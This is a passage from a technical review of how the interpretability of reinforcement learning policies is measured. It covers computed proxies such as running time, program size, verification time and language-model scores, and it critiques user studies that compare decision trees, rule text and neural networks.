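This version needs four multiplications instead of six, so it takes up less space and should run slightly faster. Unfolding puts all policies into the same language but doesn't guarantee that each one is in its simplest form. Run time and size in bytes therefore share this weakness with the weighted node count.

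### Time for one action and size for the whole policy

Kohler and colleagues use the two measurements as proxies for the two kinds of effort that Lipton distinguished. The time per action stands for the effort of working out a single output, and the size of the program stands for the effort of understanding the whole policy. Research on classifiers has also defined comprehensibility in both ways. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al., 2016) quotes one definition about the logic behind a prediction and another about how well people grasp the classifier.

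Decision trees were the fastest, but MLPs could be smaller than trees. In mountain car, for example, a balanced tree with 128 leaves would make 7 comparisons to choose an action, but its program would contain 127 comparisons and 128 actions. An MLP with two hidden layers of 4 neurons would have a much shorter program, with 47 weights and biases, but it would use all of them for every action and perform 36 multiplications.

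The result fits Lipton's warning about deep trees, and it means that seconds and bytes don't give a single ranking of policy classes. In this example, someone who has to explain individual actions would choose the tree, while someone who has to inspect every line might choose the network. There is no conversion between seconds and bytes that would settle the choice for someone who has to do both.

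The time per action is an average over the states the policy visits while it runs. A lopsided tree may need two comparisons for common states and ten for rare ones. Its average time would be low, even though the rare states may be the ones an engineer has to explain after an accident. Reporting the longest path alongside the average would solve this problem.

A program's size depends on how it is written. Rounding a constant from fifteen decimal places to three makes the program smaller. Replacing "velocity" with "v" does too, but possibly makes it harder to read. Python requires indentation inside an "if" statement, so each further level of a nested tree adds spaces. Using fixed conventions for names and rounding keeps the comparison fair within one study, but sizes from different studies are comparable only if the studies share those conventions.

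Kohler and colleagues plot each measurement against the reward that the policies earn. An MLP gave the best trade-off on LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land gently, and a tree gave the best trade-off on Pong. MLPs tended to earn more reward on the small control problems, and trees on the Atari games. Greater interpretability, by these measures, did not always reduce performance and sometimes improved it. One plausible reason is that a small policy lacks the capacity to copy a network's oddities and so learns only its general strategy.

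Kohler and colleagues conclude that no policy class offers the best trade-off on every task, so researchers need a method for comparing classes. The first part depends on the proxies being right. An MLP consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so its success on LunarLander might disappear if people find arithmetic much harder than the running time would indicate. The differences in reward don't depend on the proxies, and are already a good reason for a designer to try more than one class.

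### The evidence behind "similar conclusions as user studies"

Kohler and colleagues consider their method sound partly because it reproduces two results about readers that they take to be established, namely that large trees are harder to understand than small ones and that trees are easier to understand than models built from equations. The works they cite for these results do not appear to be user studies.

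Freitas, Wieser and Apweiler (2010) argue in their review, *On the Importance of Comprehensible Classification Models for Protein Function Prediction*, that biologists benefit from models they can read. They compare the advantages of trees, rule sets and other forms, but report no participants of their own. They say researchers broadly agree that trees and rule sets are more comprehensible than neural networks, but have not agreed on which form is the most comprehensible.

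Freitas and colleagues do support Kohler and colleagues' claim about oblique trees. They say oblique comparisons are considerably more difficult for biologists to interpret because such comparisons typically involve equations with several variables. This is a reasonable judgement by people who know the field, but they offer no test of it. The experiment they discuss at this point compared how well oblique and ordinary trees predicted protein functions, and the oblique trees did no better.

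The review mentions one case in which experts judged a learning program's output. Senior doctors considered some classification rules novel and more accurate than the knowledge of some junior doctors. They judged the rules' medical content, so their verdict can't show whether the same knowledge would have been harder to read as an equation.

One observation in the review conflicts with the proxies. Freitas and colleagues report that people often consider a rule set simpler to interpret than the equivalent decision tree, because they can read each rule separately. A balanced tree with 8 leaves contains 7 comparisons and uses 3 of them to choose each action. Rewriting each path as its own rule gives 8 rules with 3 conditions each, or 24 conditions. Unless some conditions can be dropped, the rule set is the larger program. It will usually be slower too, because the program may have to test several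 rules before one applies, so both proxies would then favour the tree.

The other works that Kohler and colleagues cite seem to offer no more direct evidence. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) reviews measures of comprehensibility and introduces a metric for justifiability, meaning whether a model agrees with what experts already know. It applies this metric to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. *Building comprehensible customer churn prediction models with advanced rule induction techniques* (Verbeke, Martens and colleagues, 2011) surveys work on predicting customer churn and argues that readable rules help a company see why customers leave. *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrac, 1999) presents learning methods suited to medical databases, including ways to derive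 symbolic rules. The abstracts of these three papers mention no experiment with readers.

Kohler and colleagues also list a later review, *Comprehensible Classification Models* (Freitas, 2014), among the user studies. The review discusses the drawbacks of using a model's size as the only criterion of comprehensibility, which is awkward for a method that uses size as one of its two measurements.

Kohler and colleagues do not cite an existing user study of these questions. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave people problems to solve with models in several formats, including trees and oblique rules, and recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Testing a program's running time in seconds and size in bytes against such data would be much more informative than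 comparing them with reviewers' opinions.

The agreement that Kohler and colleagues found still has some value. A proxy that ranked a tree with 128 leaves as more readable than one with 8 would be hard to take seriously, and the proxies pass that test when measured on the unfolded programs but not on the library versions. But specialists' judgments and the proxies may agree simply because both are based on the idea that fewer and simpler operations are easier to follow. An experiment with readers would have to test that idea.

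### Processor time and human effort

To calculate the left score in the mountain car policy, a person has to multiply 30.83 by the velocity. To follow a branch of a tree, the person only has to see whether, say, −0.5 is greater than −0.3. Most people can make the comparison at a glance but need a calculator or paper for the multiplication. In an unfolded Python program, the two operations take roughly the same time, because Python spends most of that time reading and dispatching each instruction rather than doing the arithmetic.

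The time per action is therefore roughly a count of the operations the program performs, with comparisons, additions and multiplications weighted almost equally. The Python interpreter and the processor determine these weights, so the researcher can't adjust them to favour a particular policy. But they are no more based on how people read programs than the weights in the node count are.

As with the node count, the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The linear mountain car policy has 14 operations, while a tree might make 20 comparisons to reach an action. If every operation has a weight of 1, the linear policy ranks as faster, with a total of 14 against 20. But suppose, for illustration, that an addition takes a person three times as long as a comparison and a multiplication ten times as long. A person would then need 6 × 10 + 6 × 3 + 2 = 80 units of time for the linear policy and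 still only 20 for the tree, even though the linear policy is faster on a computer.

The ranking of small trees depends less on the choice of weights. A tree with 7 comparisons beats the linear policy under both sets of weights, and the second set widens the gap. The finding that decision trees do best on time would probably hold under more realistic weights, since trees consist of the operations that people find easiest. The weights matter more when a deep tree is compared with a short formula, or an oblique tree with few comparisons is compared with an ordinary tree that has many.

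People can also save effort in ways that an unfolded program can't. An engineer who sees that the car is moving left at nearly full speed may know at once that the left score will be the highest, and skip the exact calculation. After working through twenty states, the engineer may notice a pattern and stop calculating, whereas the program carries out the same operations for every state. A calculator or spreadsheet also reduces the extra effort of a multiplication. Processor time can therefore understate the effort of using equations in one setting and overstate it in another, depending on whether the reader needs an exact action or only a rough idea, and on the tools available.

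It would not be difficult to design a direct test of whether faster policies take people less effort. A researcher could give people unfolded policies with different mixtures of comparisons, additions and multiplications, time their answers, and estimate how much time each operation adds. Kohler and colleagues did not run this test, so their timings can't show that a policy twice as fast takes a person half the effort.

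### The cost of proving a property

Another computed proxy is the time a computer needs to prove a property of a policy, for example that the policy never pushes right when the car is rolling left at a speed of 0.05 or more. In formal verification, a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, here a state in which the car rolls left at that speed and the policy pushes right. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the property holds for every state in the range, including those that no test run reached.

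For a decision tree, the solver only has to find the leaves that a car in this range could reach and check whether any of them outputs "push right". The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree.

The proof for the linear mountain car policy is just as easy, and a person can do it by hand. The right score minus the left score is −1.732 × position + 39.067 × velocity − 0.521. For cars that roll left at 0.05 or faster, this difference is greatest when the position is as far left as possible, at −1.2, and the velocity is exactly −0.05. Even there it is about −0.40, so the left score always exceeds the right score in this range, and the car never pushes right.

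An MLP is harder to check because its neurons make the policy nonlinear. Suppose each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. For any fixed pattern of zero and non-zero neurons, the network reduces to a linear policy, which the solver can check as above. But a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 4.3 billion for two layers of 16 neurons. Solvers can rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but the work can still grow quickly because the maximum number of patterns doubles with each added neuron.

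*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, treated ease of verification as a main reason for using trees. The paper presented a tree for a toy version of Pong and a proof that the tree never loses. Such a proof is valuable in itself because it may spare an engineer from reading the policy, but for the same reason it measures the policy's readability only indirectly.

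In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define one class of models as more interpretable than another if certain questions about a model's outputs are computationally easier to answer for the first class. By this definition, linear and tree-based models are both more interpretable than neural networks, under some standard assumptions of complexity theory.

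Whether a linear model or a tree is more interpretable depends on the question. One problem that Barceló and colleagues study is to find the smallest set of input values that is enough on its own to fix the output. This is easy to compute for a linear model, by starting with the inputs that contribute most, but hard in general for a tree. Another is to count how many ways of filling in the remaining inputs lead to a given output when some inputs are fixed. This is hard for a linear model but easy for a tree, where the counts from the leaves can be added up. So even an exact mathematical definition of interpretability doesn't give a single ranking of rules and equations.

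Kohler and colleagues describe this work as showing that the computation needed to verify an MLP grows exponentially with its number of parameters. That claim is somewhat stronger than the theorems, which establish that some questions about networks belong to classes of problems with no known fast general method. The theorems concern the worst case, so a particular small network may still be quick to verify.

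To check their measurements, Kohler and colleagues also verified properties of unfolded MLPs, and found that the networks with larger and slower programs took much longer to verify. The proxies therefore agree with one another for networks. Because the test included only MLPs, we can't conclude from it that seconds and bytes rank trees and linear policies in the same order as verification does. All of these quantities also tend to rise with the number of neurons, so we should expect some agreement.

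Verification time probably reflects the effort of inspecting a policy better than the effort of predicting a single action, because an inspector who asks whether the policy ever does something dangerous has to consider whole regions of states, as a solver does. The inspector's effort can still differ greatly from the solver's, since a person can't check thousands of leaves in a moment as a solver can. Verification time also depends on the solver and the property it has to prove, so a faster solver would make the same policy look more interpretable.

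### Scores from a language model

Large language models can read and write programs, so they could substitute for human readers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2024) uses them to score interpretability. One model receives the policy's program and a description of the programming language, and explains the program in ordinary English. A second model tries to reconstruct the program from the explanation, without access to the original. The score measures how similarly the reconstructed and original policies behave.

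A score based on behaviour doesn't drop if the second model writes a(b + c) where the original had ab + ac, because the two policies take the same actions. Most of the other proxies are affected by such differences in form.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on policies for a real-time strategy game, some written by people and others by a search program. They also made obfuscated versions, which are deliberately hard to read, and these consistently scored lower. This is a better check than most proxies have received, because obfuscation changes how readable a program is but not its purpose. But the difference it makes is large and obvious, and a score that detects it may still not show whether a tree with 16 leaves is easier for people than a formula with four variables.

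An explanation of the mountain car policy could list the nine numbers in the program and how to combine them. The second model would then reproduce the policy exactly, but nobody would have understood anything about driving the car. A more helpful explanation would be that the car mostly pushes in the direction it is moving, and stops pushing when it is fast and close to the goal. A program written from that description would behave a little differently and receive a lower score. The score is therefore meaningful only if the researcher prevents the first model from giving the program itself as the explanation, and it will depend on how strictly the researcher enforces this rule.

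Kohler and colleagues mention the work of Bashir and colleagues as well, but describe it in terms of perplexity, which is a different quantity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the text consists of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ on the basis of the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

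A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. If it gave each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity is simple to compute for a policy because it requires neither an explanation nor a reconstruction.

Perplexity, however, would have serious faults as a measure of interpretability. Because it is an average per token, a long program with a thousand similar "if" statements could have a low perplexity. The digits of a learned constant such as 30.830 are hard to predict and would raise the perplexity, even where a reader could round the number to 30 without losing anything. Standard code that appears in many textbooks would be easy to predict, whether or not a plant engineer could follow it. The reconstruction score is more promising because it depends on what the program does.

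Either score also depends on which language model the researcher uses. A newer model may explain and rebuild programs that an older one could not, so the same policy could score higher a year later even though people find it no easier to read. If a model can reconstruct nearly every policy in a study, the scores will bunch near the maximum and no longer separate readable programs from unreadable ones. Researchers can reduce the first problem by naming the exact model and using it for all the policies they compare. To spread the scores out again, they would need a weaker model or harder conditions, and only a comparison with people could show which of these best matches human readers.

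## Asking people to predict the policy's action

In forward simulation, a participant works out which action a policy would take in a given state. This directly measures how well people can follow the policy. A policy that is hard to work through should lead to wrong or slow answers. Few studies have used this test on reinforcement learning policies, and most of them compared a tree or a list with a neural network.

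### How the test works

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the task next action prediction and defines it for any kind of explanation. When the policy is readable and serves as its own explanation, the participant usually sees it as a diagram or text beside the values of the state variables, then selects an action or types a number. The experimenter repeats this for several states and, in a comparison, several policies.

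Experimenters usually record the share of right answers, the time taken and a rating of how easy the policy was to follow. Each of these can mislead. Cart-pole has two actions, so a participant who guesses on five states has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people read rules extracted from a driving network and predicted which of two steering angles the robot would choose. They did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the rules were of some use, but beating chance is a low standard, and the paper describes the study as minimal. When a policy returns a number, guessing hardly ever works, but the experimenter has to decide how large a rounding error to accept. Times mean little without accuracy, since the fastest participants may have given up on the arithmetic. Ratings are opinions and may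 not match how well participants predicted the policy's actions.

When participants read a copy of a network, such as a decision tree, the experimenter must choose whether to score their predictions against the copy's actions or the network's. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that decision trees copied two agents in a simulated search and rescue task with 83% to 100% accuracy, depending on the agent and its behaviour. Someone who read the least accurate tree perfectly would still mispredict about one in six of the agent's actions. Scoring against the tree therefore measures how well participants read it, while scoring against the agent mixes their mistakes with the tree's. This problem doesn't arise when the tree itself runs the system, because the tree's actions are then the agent's actions.

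### Training, order, layout and prior knowledge

A participant who has never seen a decision tree may predict the wrong action because nobody explained which branch means "yes", so experimenters give some training first. In the search and rescue study, participants went through slides and a tutorial on the interface and the environment before answering questions. The training has to be equally good for every type of policy in the comparison, which is difficult when one type takes much longer to explain than another.

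The order of the policies matters when the same people try several of them. If everyone reads the network last, tiredness will lower their scores on it, although practice with the state variables may raise them. The usual remedy is to use every possible order equally often, which means six orders for three policies.

Layout is harder to control. A rule list looks like text, a tree is a diagram, and researchers often draw a network as a web of lines with a number on each. Differences in response time can come from the layout, even if the calculations are equally demanding. An experimenter can check this by showing the same policy in two layouts.

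Prior knowledge can replace reading altogether. Anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand knows roughly which way to push the cart, and may give the right answer without looking at the policy. The experimenter can choose states in which the policy does something unexpected, or ask for predictions before showing the policy and subtract that score. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which compares explanations in the form of trees and of text, scores people over two phases of four questions each:

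score = Σ c₂ₙδ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙδ₁ₙ

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the participant's stated confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and the first subscript gives the phase. Suppose a participant gets two of four right in the first phase, always with confidence 0.6, and all four right in the second phase with confidence 0.8. The first sum is 0 and the second is 3.2, so the score is 3.2. In the second phase, a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one, which penalises people who wrongly believe they understand the policy. Someone who was right and fully confident on every prediction in the first phase can't score above 0, however well they predict in the second.

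The same study recorded participants' experience with computer science, because programmers have had practice with nested conditions. A sample of programmers could make trees look easier than they would be for plant operators or drivers.

### A tree, a list and a simplified network

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a small forward simulation study with three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a decision list (another name for a rule list) and an MLP. They trained the tree and the list with gradual comparisons, which a learning algorithm can adjust in small steps, then converted each comparison into a plain test of one variable. After this conversion, the tree averaged 499.5 out of a possible 500, and the list averaged 414.4.

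Fifteen people took part through an online questionnaire. Silva and colleagues give no information about the participants' background. For each of the three policies in turn, participants traced the policy for five states and predicted its action, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a Likert scale from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). Silva and colleagues hypothesized that the tree and the list would be more interpretable than the network, as measured by the ratings, and more efficient, as measured by the time needed for the five predictions.

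Both hypotheses held. The type of policy significantly affected the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001), and participants rated both the tree (t = 6.02) and the list (t = 4.24) above the network (p < 0.0001 for each). It also significantly affected completion time (Friedman's Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001), and participants finished faster with the tree (z = −4.07) and the list (z = −5.23) than with the network (p < 0.0001 for each).

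Silva and colleagues report no effect sizes, but we can calculate them from these figures. For the ratings, partial eta squared is (2 × 19.12) / (2 × 19.12 + 28), or about 0.58, so the type of policy accounts for about 58% of the variation left after removing differences between participants' average ratings. For the times, Kendall's W is 26 / (15 × 2), or about 0.87, where 1 would mean that the three policies ranked in the same order of speed for all fifteen participants. Both effects are very large, so the small sample is not a serious reason to doubt them.

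A bigger problem is that Silva and colleagues don't report how many of each participant's 15 predictions were right. We know that people finished sooner with the tree and the list and preferred them, but not whether they followed them more accurately. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the notation from that of the policy, because the tree, the list and the network were three different policies. They would sometimes have chosen different actions in the same state, and they probably differed in length.

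Participants saw a simplified version of the network that had learned to balance the pole. To make the arithmetic manageable, Silva and colleagues had reduced its weights to binary values, and it had no activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. After the questionnaire, they showed participants the full network, and participants consistently said they would have given up on the task if they had had to use it. The comparison therefore favored the network, at least in how easy its diagram was to follow.

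### Trees with formulas in their leaves

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested interpretable continuous control trees, which output numbers instead of a choice between two pushes. Each leaf holds a short linear formula for every output.

One published tree controls a spacecraft in LunarLander. If the spacecraft's left leg isn't touching the ground, its horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and its angular velocity is above 0, the tree sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, the outputs are 0.41 and 0.48. A person simulating this decision makes three comparisons, two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction.

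The study used two simulated driving tasks, a ring road with several lanes and a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. Participants had to calculate the car's two outputs, which controlled its acceleration and its lane changes. They used the tree, an MLP and a paragraph that stated the tree's rules in words, with one sub-paragraph for each leaf. Paleja and colleagues included the paragraph because some people may not know how to read a tree. Every participant used all three versions, with three states for each, so the maximum score was six correct outputs per version. Each participant saw only one of the driving tasks, either with or without a picture of the traffic. The 34 participants, 19 women and 15 men, had an average age of 25.

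On I-94, participants calculated the outputs more accurately with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 in each case). The results on the ring road were similar. Paleja and colleagues report significance levels but no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much better people did with the tree.

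The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or rating. Because both versions contain the same policy, the comparison isolates the effect of layout unusually well, and it suggests that the tree's advantage over the network doesn't depend on drawing it as a diagram. Layout may still make some difference. If the two driving tasks had equal numbers of participants, only about 17 people contributed to the I-94 results, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

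Two of the six hypotheses failed. Paleja and colleagues had expected people to improve with practice, and to improve more with the tree than with the network. Instead, participants were most accurate and fastest on the first of the three states. They may have grown tired, but Paleja and colleagues also point out that the first state came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars on the road. Because a state's position and difficulty changed together, the study can't separate the effects of practice, tiredness and difficulty. Giving each participant the states in a random order would have solved this.

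They had also expected the traffic picture to make the policies more interpretable, but accuracy and ratings were slightly lower with it for all three versions. Participants who saw the picture took slightly longer with the tree and the paragraph, and less time with the network. The groups were small, perhaps eight or nine people each on I-94, so these differences could easily be due to chance. It isn't surprising that the picture didn't help, because the policy and the numbers fully determine the answer. A picture can only add reading time or lead people to answer with what a sensible driver would do. An engineer who wants to know whether the policy drives well might still find the picture very useful, but the test did not measure that.

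### The missing equation

Both studies compared the readable policy with a network that participants had to work through number by number. Paleja and colleagues trained networks with between 46 and 71,426 parameters on I-94, and describe the one in the user study only as a multi-layer perceptron. Even the smallest network uses all its parameters for every prediction. A four-leaf tree with two variables in each formula has 49 parameters, but a reader needs only two comparisons, four multiplications and four additions or subtractions to get both outputs. It would have been very surprising if people had found the network easier. Both results are therefore weak evidence about policies that are closer in difficulty, such as a tree and a one-line formula.

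Neither study included a compact equation as a separate condition, although Silva and colleagues came close to one by accident. In an appendix they describe the full cart-pole network as having no hidden layer and no activation functions. Such a network only adds up weighted inputs, and the policy pushes right if the total for "right" exceeds the total for "left". Subtracting one total from the other gives a rule of the form

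push right if k₁ρ + k₂ρ̇ + k₃θ + k₄θ̇ + c > 0

where ρ and ρ̇ are the cart's position and velocity. This is an equation-based policy with four multiplications, four additions and one comparison. Silva and colleagues call its drawing "exceptionally complicated", and it was this drawing that participants said would have made them give up. Their reaction says a lot about network diagrams and very little about equations, because nobody showed them the one-line version. The simplified network in the questionnaire also had no activation functions, so it too could have fitted on one line.

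The driving study leaves a similar gap. Its trees had linear formulas in the leaves, and it didn't test a version with fixed numbers there, so we can't tell how many mistakes came from following branches and how many from arithmetic. Such a version would have been easy to add, since Paleja and colleagues had already trained trees whose leaf formulas used anywhere from no variables to all of them. In LunarLander, where a score above 200 counts as success, trees with one variable per formula averaged 190.1, trees with two averaged 258.4 and trees with all eight averaged 300.5. A designer would want to know how much harder each increase makes the tree to read. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between formula size, tree depth and interpretability is unclear.

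In a later study, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for the video game Pong, including one that consisted of polynomial equations. The practitioners did not predict any of the policies' actions.

A forward simulation study could fill the gap without much extra work. Participants would predict the policy's action using a tree with constant leaves, the same tree with one-variable formulas in its leaves, and a single linear formula over the same variables. The study would report accuracy and time for each. It would need to use the same states for all three, and some participants should have a calculator.

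### A newer study with features that have no names

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran a forward simulation study with 50 participants, more than in either of the other studies. They copied a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, but showed participants only the tree, partly to limit the burden on them. Each participant answered four questions about which action the tree would take, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues also measured response times. Because they tested only the tree, they could not compare rules with equations, and they name a study of several policy types as future work.

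The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, not game objects such as ghosts, walls or pellets. The numbers are labelled F1 to F16, and nobody knows what they stand for. The tree first checks whether F13 is at most 0.81. A participant can answer every question correctly by comparing numbers and still not know why Ms. Pac-Man turned left. Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of known meaning as a limitation.

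Two other details weaken the link between the study and the policy. The printed tree is cut off at a depth of three comparisons, but the full tree plays the game, so participants who used the printed tree were predicting the actions of a simplified version. The test questions also fit the printed tree badly. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but in the paper's worked examples for this game, the tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, and every feature value is below 13. The questions may be left over from an earlier version of the tree.

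### From one action to behaviour over time

In the version of cart-pole that Silva and colleagues used, a policy acts up to 500 times in one attempt. If a reader predicts each action correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of predicting 14 actions in a row correctly is below one half, even if the reader learns the new state after every action.

The share of actions a copy gets right can also be a poor guide to the return it earns. Qian and colleagues compared two copies of one LunarLander network, a decision tree and a logistic regression. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. The network was one of their weaker ones, which probably explains how a copy could do so much better. Still, a few actions at critical moments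 can matter more than hundreds of others, so a person who mispredicts 5% of actions may have misunderstood something trivial or the one manoeuvre that prevents a crash.

The decision trees for driving on I-94 illustrate what a reader could miss. Paleja and colleagues ran trees of five sizes for ten drives each and counted unsafe lane changes, including moving into a gap that is too small and trying to enter a lane that doesn't exist.

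| Leaves | Variables per formula | Average return | Unsafe lane changes in ten drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 878.72 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 899.65 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 858.62 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 910.93 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 871.80 | 9 |

The two four-leaf trees would look similar, and a participant could calculate all six outputs correctly for either. The forward simulation score would not show that one tree makes three unsafe lane changes per drive and the other makes none. The participant would have to consider how the surrounding traffic moves to find that out.

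Rare states cause a related problem. If a tree has a dangerous leaf that it uses once in 200 steps, five test states drawn at random from normal operation have only about a 2.5% chance of including one that reaches that leaf. An experimenter can deliberately include rare states, but has to know in advance which ones matter.

Even in common states, participants can predict a policy's actions correctly while misunderstanding how it chooses them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated. Kohler and colleagues found that their program for Pong used the opponent's position in one of its six comparisons. A participant who believes the program tracks only the ball will predict nearly every action correctly in the original game, but will be badly wrong in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

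Single actions can also fail to reveal a policy's goals. In the game Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies. The program that Kohler and colleagues extracted rescued at least one diver in only 18.6% of cases. After they added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, the figure rose to 98.5%. A reader could have predicted any of the original program's actions without noticing that it had no rule for bringing divers to the surface.

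Several papers propose or use questions that go beyond the agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* suggests asking for the next N actions, the worst action in a given state, or the agent's goal over the next few steps. For questions about these short-term goals, someone must choose and label suitable states by hand. In *xSRL* (2024), participants predicted whether the agent would reach its destination safely. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read or watched a summary of an agent's behaviour and picked the matching agent from three videos, which showed a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted agent and one that acted at random.

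Asking people to identify an agent's goal can expose misunderstandings that asking them to predict its next action misses. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people recruited online to identify an agent's goal, such as eating dots, surviving or losing a life, from explanations of its decisions. With one method, SARFA, which highlights the parts of the image that are relevant to an action, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants consistently mistook one goal for another rather than guessing at random. But goal questions also allow shortcuts. With another type of explanation, people could recognise the agent that was trying to lose a life from just the sign of its predicted rewards.

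Researchers can also take the policy away before asking for predictions. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw a summary of a policy and predicted the agent's actions in states that the summary left out. Unlike people who can see a complete decision tree, they had to generalise, so the result depends on how they did so. The study also simulated two kinds of reader, one that imitates the actions it has seen and one that first infers the agent's goal. On nine test states in a grid world, their accuracy was 78% or 100% when the summary suited the type of reader, and 11% or 22% when it didn't.

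Most of this work tested explanations or summaries of agents, but the same questions would suit a tree or an equation that runs the system itself. The answers are harder to interpret than those from forward simulation, because someone who wrongly predicts where the car will end up may have misread the policy or misjudged the traffic. An experimenter can separate these two causes by asking both kinds of question about the same policy. Participants who calculate every action correctly but can't predict the outcome have understood the policy's text and lack knowledge of the task.

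## Self-reported understanding against performance on a task

A participant who rates a policy as perfectly clear may still predict its next action incorrectly, so studies of readable policies need to distinguish subjective measures from objective ones. Subjective measures are participants' own reports about a policy, such as how clear it is, how much they trust it and whether they prefer it to another. Objective measures test what participants can do with the policy, such as predict its actions, find a fault or work alongside the agent. Papers often call both interpretability. Silva and colleagues, for example, relied on ratings for their claim that the tree was more interpretable than the network.

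Self-reported ratings and task performance can disagree when the alternatives being compared are close, so researchers can't rely on ratings alone, even though ratings are easier to collect. The two measures agreed in the driving study by Paleja and colleagues, where the tree beat the network on accuracy, time and ratings, but that was an easy comparison.

### One driving policy in four forms

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of presenting one policy. The policy drives a simulated car through traffic on a three-lane highway. It is a complete decision tree of depth three, with seven comparisons and eight leaves, which they took from an earlier collection of 200 policies that people had specified. Participants saw it in one of these forms:

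- Tree. A diagram of the policy.
- Basic text. A paragraph that a simple template produced from the tree.
- Modified text. The same content in simpler language, with indentation.
- Program. If-else statements in pseudo-code.

Because every form contains the whole policy, differences between the groups should come from how it is presented. All four forms consist of rules, so the experiment gives no information about equations.

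The second factor was a one-minute video of the car, shown at the start of the experiment. The same policy drove the car in both versions, but in one the car reached a finish line and in the other it crashed. Tambwekar and Gombolay wanted to know whether a bad first impression would change people's opinion of the explanation or their ability to use it. The four forms and two videos made eight groups, and each participant was in one group. The analysis covered 231 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Only 46 reported any experience with computer science.

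Participants first watched four eight-second clips of the car and predicted its next few actions from five options, such as "move right and speed up" or "none of the above". They also stated their confidence in each answer. They then repeated the tasks with the policy in front of them. Tambwekar and Gombolay counted the correct answers in the second round. They also calculated the improvement between rounds, weighting each right or wrong answer by the participant's confidence in it. The improvement score can range from −8 to 8.

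Finally, participants rated statements about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust. Most statements came from the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way of measuring how willing people are to use a technology.

The two kinds of measure favoured different forms:

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions in the second round | Tree above basic text and modified text |
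| Confidence-weighted improvement | Tree and program above modified text |
| Rated usefulness | Modified text above tree and program |
| Rated ease of use | Tree, basic text and modified text above program |
| Intention to use | Modified text above program |
| Rated trust | None |

Tambwekar and Gombolay estimate that people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four prediction questions correctly than people with the modified text (p < 0.001), and 1.1 more than people with the basic text (p < 0.01). On the confidence-weighted score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text (p < 0.001), and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher (p < 0.05). Yet people rated the modified text as more useful than either the tree or the program.

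Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance and conclude that people find text more usable than a tree, but the evidence for this preference is narrower than their conclusion. The modified text significantly beat the tree on only one of the five ratings, usefulness (p < 0.05), and the other text did not significantly beat it on any. They report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text. The evidence that people disliked the program is much clearer. Each participant also saw only one form, so nobody compared them directly, and someone who had tried both the tree and the modified text might have chosen the tree.

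Another difficulty is that the statements had participants rate "this explainable agent" rather than the form in which they had read its policy. All the groups judged the same car, which may be why trust didn't differ between the forms. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest another reason, that a simulation may not have made people feel the risks of a real self-driving car.

People who saw the car finish in the opening video had a better attitude towards the agent than people who saw it crash (p < 0.05). The video had no significant effect on their ratings of usefulness, ease of use or intention to use, and it didn't change how well they predicted the car's actions.

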